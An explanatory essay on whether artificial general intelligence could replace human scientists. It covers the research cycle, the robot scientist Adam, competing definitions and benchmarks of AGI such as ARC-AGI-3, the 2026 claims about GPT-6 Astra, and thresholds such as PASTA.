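# Artificial general intelligence as a replacement for human scientists

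## What does a scientist do, and what would it mean for a machine to take over?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches humans across a broad range of cognitive work. Definitions differ on which humans, which work and how to measure the match. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. A related but narrower idea is a machine that could do the work of a human scientist. Many people regard its arrival as what matters most for society, because new technology depends on research and because such a machine could also do research into AI.

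Most of today's candidates to replace scientists build on language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training enables them to summarise papers, write software and propose experiments. An agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps. It makes a plan, uses tools such as a search engine, checks the results and revises the plan. Whether this amounts to doing science depends on what scientists do.

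### The research cycle

Research runs in a cycle. A scientist chooses a question, forms a hypothesis, designs and runs a study, interprets the result, revises her beliefs and reports what she found. Projects often move back and forth between these stages, and mathematicians prove theorems instead of running experiments, but most research fits this outline.

A scientist first chooses a question that the available instruments can help to answer, then guesses at the answer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a survey by a researcher who has built laboratory robots for more than twenty years, gives the example of Don Swanson. In 1986 Swanson connected separate bodies of literature on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood flow to the fingers and toes. No publication had linked fish oil to the disorder. He proposed that the oil might relieve the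 symptoms, and later work supported the idea, according to *Meet Adam, the “Scientist” Who Never Sleeps* (Wang and Barabási, 2020).

A guess of this kind is an abduction, which Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, define as inferring a hypothetical fact from known ones. To test it, someone must deduce an observation that would come out differently if the guess were wrong. Designing the study means finding such an observation that the laboratory can afford to make, with controls that rule out other causes. Running the study takes manual work and instruments, and equipment sometimes breaks.

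Interpreting results is hard because when an expected effect fails to appear, either the theory is wrong or the experiment went wrong. King lists telling these apart among the abilities that more autonomous machines will need. An analysis can also be mathematically correct but answer the wrong question. After interpreting the results, the scientist adjusts her confidence in the rival hypotheses, usually modestly, and writes up the work in enough detail for others to repeat it.

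### The rest of the job

For many scientists, the research cycle takes up less than half of their working time. In the survey behind *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), 4,175 professors at about 150 large American institutions reported spending an average of 39 per cent of their time on research and 9 per cent on raising money. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022), which apparently draws on the same survey, reports that the 2,640 professors who raise funds expected to spend about 24 hours a week on other work, including about 12 on teaching. These are professors' own estimates, and a scientist in a company would teach far less. Still, a machine that did only the research would leave professors with most of their current work.

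Some of the remaining work directly affects the quality of the research. Scientists decide which problems deserve several years and a grant. They judge one another's claims when they review manuscripts and when they choose whose results to build on. Nobody can rerun every experiment, so they rely on knowing how a method tends to fail. They also train students in bench skills that written protocols leave out. And they are accountable for their results. If a finding turns out to be wrong, a named person has to correct it and loses some reputation. King's own list of what humans still do better overlaps with this work. It includes tacit experimental understanding, social intelligence, moral responsibility, and the ability to spot questions that are important rather than merely tractable.

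King, Rowland and colleagues (2009), in *The Robot Scientist Adam*, predicted that robot scientists would probably be simpler to build than general AI, because a robot scientist has no essential need to deal with its social surroundings. Elsewhere, King gives the related reason that nature does not try to deceive the experimenter, whereas people sometimes do. The prediction is plausible for the research cycle but much less so for reviewing, training and fundraising, which consist largely of dealing with people.

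### Assistance, automation and replacement

Assistance means helping a person with a task, as when a language model suggests three analyses and the scientist picks one. Automation means doing the task without the person, as a DNA sequencer does overnight. Replacement means doing the whole job, so that nobody needs the person any more. News reports about AI in science often confuse the three.

Whether a machine takes over a task can depend on the tasks next to it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps that a firm can leave to people, augment with AI or hand to AI in unbroken runs, which they call chains. In their model, whoever is relatively better at a step may not end up doing it, contrary to the usual logic of comparative advantage. A laboratory, for example, might give data analysis to a machine that does it only moderately well because the machine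 already does the steps before and after it.

Historically, the share of an occupation's tasks that machines can do has been a poor predictor of how much the occupation shrinks. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, followed the 271 occupations of the 1950 American census to 2010. Many had disappeared, some because customers stopped wanting the service (boarding-house keepers) and some because the technology they used became obsolete (telegraph operators). He could attribute only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, but the number of weaving jobs rose because cheaper cloth found many more buyers. Automation does cut jobs where demand does not respond to price in this way. It can also move work between occupations, as when desktop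 publishing software let graphic designers do what typesetters had done.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that when machines take over 90 per cent of a job, people will fill their day with the other 10. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, agrees that this can happen but says the job may equally shrink, with fewer people doing it. A simple model in *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) supports the hopeful case. It assumes that the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study has five essential tasks and a scientist does each at 90 per cent of perfect quality. The study's quality is then 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. If machines do four of the tasks perfectly, it rises to 90 per cent even if the scientist does the fifth no better than before,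 and she can now give that task her full attention. Perfecting it would have added less than 7 percentage points before and now adds 10. Because automation can make the remaining work more valuable in this way, Gans and Goldfarb expect simple counts of automatable tasks to overstate job losses wherever tasks depend on one another like this.

Jobs also survive because their tasks are hard to separate. *The task is not the job*, an economist's essay in Silicon Continent, compares accountants with bookkeeping clerks. Official projections show the number of accountants growing and the number of clerks falling, although both spend much of their time on similar figures. The accountant also interprets the law for a particular client, signs the audit and bears the legal risk. Laboratory work is similarly hard to divide, because the person who ran the experiment often knows which readings to distrust.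 The essay puts most weight on authority. Organisations need a decision-maker whom others can sue, dismiss or blame, and no legal framework yet gives an AI system that standing. This obstacle is institutional, so a machine that could do everything a laboratory head does could still need a human to sign off on its decisions.

All these arguments assume that machines will remain unable to do some part of the job. The technologies Bessen studied each automated part of an occupation, and he allows that future AI might automate whole jobs. His history therefore gives good reason to doubt that automating most of an occupation's tasks will eliminate the occupation, but much less reason to expect that people will keep the remaining tasks if a system can do those too.

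### Adam, a robot that completed the cycle

Attempts to mechanise scientific reasoning go back to the 1960s, when DENDRAL, a Stanford program, inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer readings, using rules that chemists had supplied. People gave it the data, and it ran no experiments.

King's group built robots that ran experiments. In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, King, Whelan and colleagues (2004) set a machine to work out which yeast genes did what in one small pathway that biologists already understood. Its strategy for choosing experiments was competitive with human performance, and cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as picking at random. The machine was only semi-automated. The group commissioned its successor, Adam, at the end of 2005. Adam repeated the exercise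 with slightly better results, then worked on a problem without a known answer.

Yeast contains enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) for which nobody had identified the gene. The group called these enzymes orphans, and Adam's job was to find their genes. The *Supporting Online Material* for the 2009 paper on the project describes the procedure. Adam searched a model of yeast metabolism for orphan enzymes whose reactions, if lost, should affect growth. It then looked up genes in other species that encode the same class of enzyme, and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. For one enzyme in the pathway that makes lysine, its database held a single gene, from the brown rat. Three yeast genes resembled it, so Adam formed three hypotheses, one for each gene.

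Each hypothesis was testable. If a gene encodes the enzyme, yeast without that gene should respond abnormally when the robot adds a chemical from that part of the pathway. Adam therefore compared normal and mutant yeast, each with and without the chemical. Each plate had 96 small wells, which held 24 repeats of each of the four combinations, arranged to even out the effects of position on the plate. Robot arms moved the plates between the freezer, incubators and readers. Adam could start up to a thousand experiments a day, and a typical experiment ran for four days.

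Adam could measure only how much light passed through the cultures. It calculated growth curves from this, and a machine-learning method then determined whether the mutant's response really differed from the normal one. The result counted for or against the hypothesis, and a confirmed link could go into the metabolic model before the next round. King explains in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists* that Adam gave every hypothesis a probability and tried to find the series of experiments that would eliminate all but one at the lowest expected cost.

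Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. In *The Automation of Science*, the 2009 paper, King and colleagues counted 12 of the hypotheses as both new and confirmed. Six others already had good evidence in the literature, but Adam's database lacked it. One was probably wrong, and the result for the last was not statistically significant. King's magazine article gives seven as already known, and Wang and Barabási include the six among the twelve, which the paper's table contradicts. The team purified the proteins from the three lysine genes and tested them by hand, confirming Adam's conclusion. One of the three genes was already labeled correctly in a public database, so the conclusion was new for two of them.

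Adam's designers had made many decisions beforehand. They chose the organism and the question, wrote the metabolic model, froze the database in October 2006, stocked the freezer with mutant strains and decided that every hypothesis would take the form "this gene encodes that enzyme". These choices limited what Adam could discover because, as King's later survey states, "a scientist can discover only what its language enables it to represent." For example, Adam found strong evidence that a gene called BCY1 encodes the enzyme glutaminase, but this was probably a mistake. Other researchers had shown that the gene's product helps to regulate other enzymes, which might explain the odd growth even if BCY1 does not encode glutaminase. Adam's model contained no regulation of that kind, so the robot could not form or test this explanation.

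Some critics said that Adam looked more like an assistant than a scientist, and King agreed that they were partly justified. The hardware broke down often enough to need a technician. The findings were modest, and two years after publication he knew of nobody outside his group who had tried to reproduce them. He was less willing to accept the older objection, which goes back to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what people order it to do. He replied, as Alan Turing had, that teachers do not get all the credit for their pupils' discoveries. That seems fair about credit. By the definitions above, though, Adam automated nearly the whole cycle for one narrow question but did not replace any scientists, and the paper had thirteen human authors.

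### Doing the tasks and delivering the understanding

Society pays for science because it wants reliable and usable understanding, meaning findings that hold up when others check them and that people can build on. Carrying out a scientist's tasks is one way to produce that understanding, but the number of tasks a machine performs doesn't determine how much it produces. AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, does almost none of the research cycle. People chose the problem, the training data and the measure of success. Yet its public database offers predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, while Adam went through nearly every stage and produced a dozen gene assignments. Eve, Adam's successor, searches for promising drugs and uses each round of results to choose which compounds to test next. It can do this without a theory of why a compound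 works.

Recent language-model systems can go from an idea to a finished manuscript, but King judges the insights in such work to be largely incremental and tied to the code that people supplied at the start. A well-formed paper used to be fair evidence that somebody had understood something, but it is weaker evidence now that a program can produce many papers.

Physicists have long disagreed about how far machines can go beyond routine discovery. King cites two Nobel laureates, Philip Anderson, who argued that the most profound, paradigm-shifting science may not be accessible to automation, and Frank Wilczek, who wrote that in a hundred years the best physicist will be a machine. Neither view settles what to measure in the meantime. Adam ranks far above AlphaFold by number of completed stages, but below it by number of useful results. This is a good reason to report a system's autonomy separately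 from the importance of its discoveries, as King does.

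## How is artificial general intelligence defined and measured?

King compares machines with scientists, but most people who judge AI's progress compare it with humans in general. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997. He meant systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001. It caught on among researchers who thought chess programs and other specialised systems had distracted the field from its original goal.

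Later definitions of artificial general intelligence are of four types, based on economic value, breadth of performance, a profile of mental abilities, or the ability to learn. A system can meet one definition but not another.

### Economic value

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a charter in 2018 that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To qualify, a system would have to outperform people, not just match them, and work largely on its own. But the charter doesn't list the work or provide a way to count it. Anyone applying the definition would have to decide whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, and whether plumbing and nursing are included.

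*AGI*, a briefing by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes two other economic tests. One is 100 billion dollars in profits, which OpenAI and Microsoft used between themselves, according to a December 2024 news report. The other comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who has said that true AGI would mean economic growth of 10 per cent.

Tests based on profit or growth are attractive because accountants and statisticians already measure both. The objection is that these tests don't measure intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI* that narrow technologies such as the iPhone earn billions without being intelligent. A very capable system might also earn little if competitors sold something similar or regulators kept it off the market.

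METR uses "artificial general intelligence" to mean AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, even on difficult projects that last months. This definition is far more useful for considering whether AI could replace scientists, but it is also much harder to test, because such projects take months to run and need experts to judge them.

### Breadth and performance

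In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems on both performance relative to people and generality, meaning whether a system does a single task or a wide range of non-physical ones. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces their table. The performance levels above "No AI" are Emerging (level with an unskilled person or somewhat better), Competent (the median skilled adult), Expert (the 90th percentile), Virtuoso (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). Morris and colleagues rated the chess computer Deep Blue as a narrow Virtuoso and the ChatGPT and Gemini of the time as Emerging AGI, the lowest general level above "No AI".

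The scheme separates two things that arguments about AGI often conflate, and it replaces a single threshold with a series of levels, but nobody can yet apply it precisely. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them distinguish a general system from a narrow one, or how to establish the human levels for comparison. Morris calls the choice of tasks "an active area of research". Without a specified set of tasks, a claim that a model has reached Competent AGI depends mostly on which tasks the speaker has in mind.

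### A profile of mental abilities

For over a century, psychologists have sorted human abilities by testing large numbers of people and grouping the tests on which the same people do well. Most intelligence tests now follow the resulting Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has general intelligence at the top, about a dozen broad abilities below it, and many narrow ones below those. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow this structure. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they score a system on ten broad abilities worth ten points each, with a total of 100 per cent meaning AGI.

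Many of the tasks are easy for people. The test of long-term memory storage, for instance, includes remembering the name of someone the subject met the day before. The test of reasoning includes a card-sorting task in which the subject must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". The published scores for two of OpenAI's models are as follows.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
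|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two scores in August 2026, so none of that year's models had an official score. Full marks in mathematics require arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, which a good student finishes before starting any research.

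The total score can be very misleading. A system with full marks in nine of the ten abilities and zero in long-term memory storage would score 90 per cent and appear close to general intelligence. In a six-month yeast study, it could design a sensible experiment on any given day, but it would not remember that March's plates were contaminated, that the team dropped a hypothesis in April, or that one incubator runs warm. Somebody would have to tell it everything again each day. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same 90 per cent example, compare the condition to amnesia, and recommend reporting the score for each ability alongside the total.

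Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and changes the arithmetic. His complaint is that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. He replaces it with the generalised mean, which for ten scores s₁ to s₁₀ is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can bring close to zero. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 per cent (his starting figure, a point above the published total) to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7. The score of the imaginary system with no long-term memory would fall from 90 per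 cent to a little under 40.

The direction of this correction seems right, but the exact numbers are less trustworthy. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati sets a tiny minimum for each score, and the result depends on the size of that minimum and on the range of p. He also notes that his figure for GPT-5 is closer than the plain average to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning benchmark, but agreement on a couple of models is weak evidence for a formula.

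Researchers also disagree about what counts as part of the system being tested. Developers commonly compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it a very long record of everything that has happened so far, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide a defect. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, would test the whole system, including any built-in tools and modules, though they admit this is a little like concluding that a person has become more intelligent because she was given a calculator. The second approach seems more relevant to replacing scientists, since they rely on notebooks too. But the system's notes would have to be good enough to sustain a project for months, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that current workarounds can do that.

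The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 also has ten parts. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. An evaluator would give a system many tasks for each faculty, keep the tasks secret so that developers cannot train on them, and have an independent party check the results. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The system would receive a percentile for each faculty but no overall score, so high scores on other faculties could not obscure a severe memory deficit.

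Burnell and colleagues illustrate this plan with three hypothetical systems. They report no results for real systems because almost no good tests exist for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

Both frameworks face the objection that tests designed for people may not show the same thing about a machine. If a person passes a bar exam, we can infer a good deal about what else she can do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that this inference fails for a machine, which may be repeating its training data. The psychologist Gary Lupyan doubts the tests even for people, and regards them as snapshots of what a culture currently values. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the Hendrycks definition does not settle whether a system may wait for somebody to prompt it. This matters for research because most of a scientist's job is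 not answering questions from others.

### The ability to learn

A test of current abilities rewards knowledge as well as intelligence. Some researchers would rather measure how well a system copes with situations it has never met. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and distilled them into one sentence, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

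Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, meaning anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simpler environments count for more. Σ denotes the sum of the weighted rewards over all environments in E, and that sum, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

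Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent whose expected reward is 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one scores 0.1 for the first and about 0.0001 for the second. Doubling its expected reward in the complex environment would add about another 0.0001.

Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as a good scientist does. But *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that need 100 bits or fewer, even though almost all environments need more. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, and a realistic laboratory would take vastly more, so skill in one would barely affect an agent's score. A defender could answer that an agent which does well across all the simple environments has probably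 learned something general. The measure also has more practical problems. The value of K depends on which reference computer one uses to write the programs, and there is no general method for calculating it. The formula also includes no human benchmark, so it doesn't set a score at which AGI begins. The highest scorer, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes, is AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody can build.

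François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a similar idea testable. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how quickly a system picks up a new skill, regardless of how good it already is at others. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, test-takers saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to find the rule that turned one grid in each pair into the other.

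*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the latest version, a set of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Players get a handful of keys and sometimes the ability to click on a cell, but no explanation of the controls or the aim. They have to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and then win a series of levels that grow harder by combining what came before. The games contain no words or numbers and rely only on knowledge nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can collide. People can solve all of them. A system's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time, so blind trial and error lowers the score. Thinking between moves is not counted.

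In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Six months later OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness, which produced the lower score, is the same for every company's model and lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI designed the other harness to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories. The lower score is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher one is probably a better guide to what a customer would get.

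With its own context features, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize set that baseline by testing roughly 500 members of the public. It had expected people to remain more efficient in moves than machines, and admits that it was wrong. Even so, ARC Prize says of Astra that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which are mostly absent in the real world.

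Counting moves also leaves out nearly all the other resources a system uses, including money and the enormous amount of text and practice that went into training it. Astra's run on the standard harness cost about 26,000 dollars. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that training distorted scores on the two earlier benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's numbering of the colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it. Companies can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions, so high scores may reflect practice more than quick learning. ARC Prize responds by building new tests, and describes the gap it wants to measure as a moving target. This is reasonable for research, but it means that no result on any one of its tests will establish that AGI exists.

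### Legg's ladder and Hassabis's demand

Legg now prefers several levels to a single threshold. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Superintelligence goes beyond full AGI. Legg expects full AGI to follow minimal AGI by three to six years, so two people who agree with him could still give dates for "AGI" that are years apart if they mean different levels.

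His proposed test starts with a large collection of ordinary cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to every detail of the system would then search for weak points, and the system passes if they find none after months of trying. This avoids the trouble with averages, since one serious gap is enough to fail. Like a security audit, though, the test depends on how skilled the searchers are.

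Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reserves the term for something close to Legg's upper level. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) quotes him at Davos in January 2026 asking for a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". The system would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture or a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity; solving an equation or proving a conjecture would not be enough. In art, it would have to invent a genre. Hassabis would also require physical intelligence of the kind elite athletes have.

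No single person could meet Hassabis's standard, which requires one system to match the achievements of people as different as Einstein, Mozart and Olympic athletes. He argues that human brains have achieved each of these things, so a general artificial mind should be able to as well. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly refuse to measure a machine against the combined skills of everyone. The two sides disagree about whether "human-level" refers to a person or to the species, and evidence about AI systems cannot settle that. Hassabis's version is also hard to measure, because people in a field may need years to recognise a breakthrough. One attempt to avoid this problem is the "Einstein test", which checks whether a system could have found general relativity from what physicists knew beforehand.

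### Which definitions require scientific discovery?

Few of the definitions make discovery a condition, and the ones that do are mostly the ones without a working test.

| Definition of AGI | Compared with | Does a system have to make discoveries? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Humans at most paid work | No, since research is a small part of paid work |
| 100 billion dollars in profit | Nobody | No |
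| METR | Experts in non-physical work | Very probably, since months-long expert projects include research |
| Levels of AGI | Skilled adults | Only if research is among the chosen tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with secondary education | No |
| ARC Prize | Humans learning a new skill | Yes by the definition, no by the test |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Most people | No |
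| Legg's full AGI | Exceptional people | Yes |
| Hassabis | The greatest scientists, artists and athletes | Yes |

Legg and Hutter's formula is missing from the table because it sets no threshold.

ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers research, because research is a skill that humans acquire and a system that could learn anything a human can would learn to do it. ARC-AGI-3 resembles a small version of the research cycle, in which the player explores, forms a hypothesis about the rules and tests it. But a designer has chosen each problem and made sure that an ordinary person can solve it within about twenty minutes. Scientists have no assurance that a problem has a solution, or that they could find it so quickly.

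Burnell and colleagues decided against adding creativity as a faculty. People usually call an idea creative if it is new and good, and it is hard to judge objectively whether a wholly new idea is good. The ten faculties do include some of the abilities involved in creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking. A system could still reach the 99th percentile in all ten without having had an original scientific idea, because hardly anyone in a representative sample of adults has had one.

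Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out expertise. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares their ten abilities with a standard list of sixteen from the psychological literature. Theirs omits touch, smell and bodily movement, among others, and apparently also domain-specific knowledge, which is most of what separates a chemist from other educated adults. Hendrycks and colleagues also separately define "Recursive AI", which could carry out all AI research and development without human input and might come before or after AGI. On their terms, a machine could replace AI researchers but not qualify as AGI because it could not follow a film, or it could score 100 per cent and still be no use in a laboratory.

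### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing and said it was not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era. In an interview, he said he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September.

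AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published four days later, notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It therefore compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. The results are strong but uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, but a different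 and more capable internal model had produced it.

The claims look strongest when AGI is defined by breadth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, because people can ask such a model to attempt anything they can put into words. If he is right, Brockman and Huang were correct but late. Agüera y Arcas told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that the level of intelligence is a separate matter. The early language models could be general without being very good, just as a pocket calculator is superhuman despite being narrow.

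Astra reaches human level on ARC-AGI-3, although the benchmark's makers refuse to draw Huang's conclusion. The claim is much weaker under OpenAI's own charter, which requires outperforming humans at most valuable work. A score of 41 per cent on a test of automation is hard to reconcile with that standard, though no benchmark measures it directly. The AI governance researcher Rebecca Johnson told Information Age that the company's definitions expose serious flaws in what people were saying about Astra. Axios wrote in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that it was still unclear how Astra would handle advanced real-world tasks without critical errors.

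Astra can't be judged by the psychometric definitions, because nobody has published a Hendrycks score or a ten-faculty profile for it. Nor has anyone reported the months of searching that Legg's minimal AGI would require. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, confidently predicted that such a search would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. His prediction could be tested fairly easily.

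The claims fail Hassabis's standard, as far as anyone has shown. Ben Goertzel, whose book made the term AGI popular, told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early researcher, raised an objection closer to Chollet's, that a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the whole internet first.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions". He pointed instead to his bet with Miles Brundage, in which a system would have to complete at least eight of ten agreed tasks. Forrester, a consultancy, replied in a blog post, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, that Marcus was moving the goalposts, because he had co-authored the Hendrycks definition and several of the ten tasks look to Forrester more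 like superintelligence. Marcus's two standards are inconsistent, but this does not support Huang's claim, because Astra has not met the Hendrycks definition either.

### Is the term too vague to be useful?

Some people conclude that we should stop using the term. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines. Different problems need different abilities, she argues, and these can work against each other. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are still changing, which also makes them poor at long-term planning. She calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called the term underdefined and would prefer to talk about superintelligence. Hassabis, who wants to keep the term, replied that it should not become a marketing term, a complaint similar to Gopnik's.

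Gopnik's argument counts against the idea of a single master ability, but much less against the approach of Burnell and colleagues, who measure ten faculties separately and never add them up. The practical objection is harder to answer. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks no regulation can fit every definition of AGI, and the same is true of contracts and forecasts. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their paper because they feared that the standard would keep shifting, and within a year one of them was citing a different standard.

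The term "AGI" probably does little harm in conversation if the speaker says which threshold she means. Even then, it is a poor guide to whether AI can replace scientists, because a system can meet the definitions that come with a usable test without doing any research. A few writers have avoided this problem by defining their threshold in terms of scientific work, as Bennett does with his "artificial scientist" and Karnofsky does with PASTA.

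## Which thresholds compare machines with scientists?

A machine must do research to meet any threshold based on scientific work. These thresholds differ in which scientist the machine has to match, how much of the job it has to do and how much help it may have, so a single system could pass one and fail the others.

### PASTA

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky tried to forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To avoid the dispute over AGI, he described a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement (PASTA), meaning AI that could take over essentially "all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology. This covers more than a scientist's job, since it includes engineering work such as designing a manufacturing process.

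PASTA can be one system or a collection. Karnofsky imagines developers training some AIs to write papers, others to criticise blueprints, and others to judge whether a paper contains an original idea or an error, with "manager" AIs assigning the work. Such a collection could emerge without an overall plan. Companies might build each system for its own customers until, at some point, a set of them could do everything in science and technology that formerly required a human, even if none of them was generally intelligent.

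Under Karnofsky's threshold, people could keep only a small and limited set of tasks, as he conceded in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post from October of the same year. If AI could do 99 per cent of what research requires but couldn't run the experiments, or could run them but couldn't get regulators to approve them, the last 1 per cent might hold back all the rest.

He is more lenient about how many fields AI must cover. The consequences he expects might follow if AI fully automated only the improvement of computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. A collection of systems that could not do botany could therefore still have the effects that made him interested in PASTA.

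### STEM-level AGI and the artificial scientist

The term "STEM-level AGI" (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics) comes from online debates about the risks of AI. It means AI at least as productive as a human scientist who makes a variety of original contributions to a hard science. Such a scientist applies abstract theories to real phenomena, designs experiments and new technology, operates equipment, and has ideas that turn out to be true and advance her field. The AI has to do the full range of scientific work, so a language model that only answers questions about chemistry would not qualify. It doesn't have to reach Nobel level, and people may still do some odd things in the field better.

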